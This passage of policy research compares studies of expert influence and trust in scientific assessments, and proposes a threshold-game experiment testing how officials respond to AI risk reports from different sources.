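Haas argues that uncertainty gives experts influence, because confused officials ask for advice, but in Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold games it destroys cooperation. Both findings can hold, since officials may listen to experts because they are uncertain and then fail to agree because the experts couldn't make them certain enough. In 1958, officials listened to seismologists because they were uncertain, and within a year disputes over the seismologists' estimates had made an agreement harder to reach.

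The comparative studies and the surveys differ more on trust. Cash and colleagues treat fair procedures as a major influence on whether people use an assessment, while Krebs found in the United States that a legal verdict could outweigh readers' goodwill towards the institution. The difference may come from the subject, since farmers stand to gain from believing an El Niño forecast, but citizens do not stand to gain from believing that their country's army committed a crime. Assessments of AI could be of either kind. A government would probably accept a report on how to secure its data centres much more readily than one accusing its leading company of hiding a dangerous model.

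None of these studies tested an AI assessment. Researchers could test one by having current and former officials from several countries play a threshold game in which a written report estimates the danger point. Some groups would read a wide range for that point and others a narrow one. The report would come from an international panel, a rival government or a company, and half of the versions would blame someone for an earlier incident. If officials contributed more after reading a narrow range from any source, governments would do best to spend most of the money on better measurement. If officials ignored the same range whenever it came from a rival, joint research would be a better use of the money.
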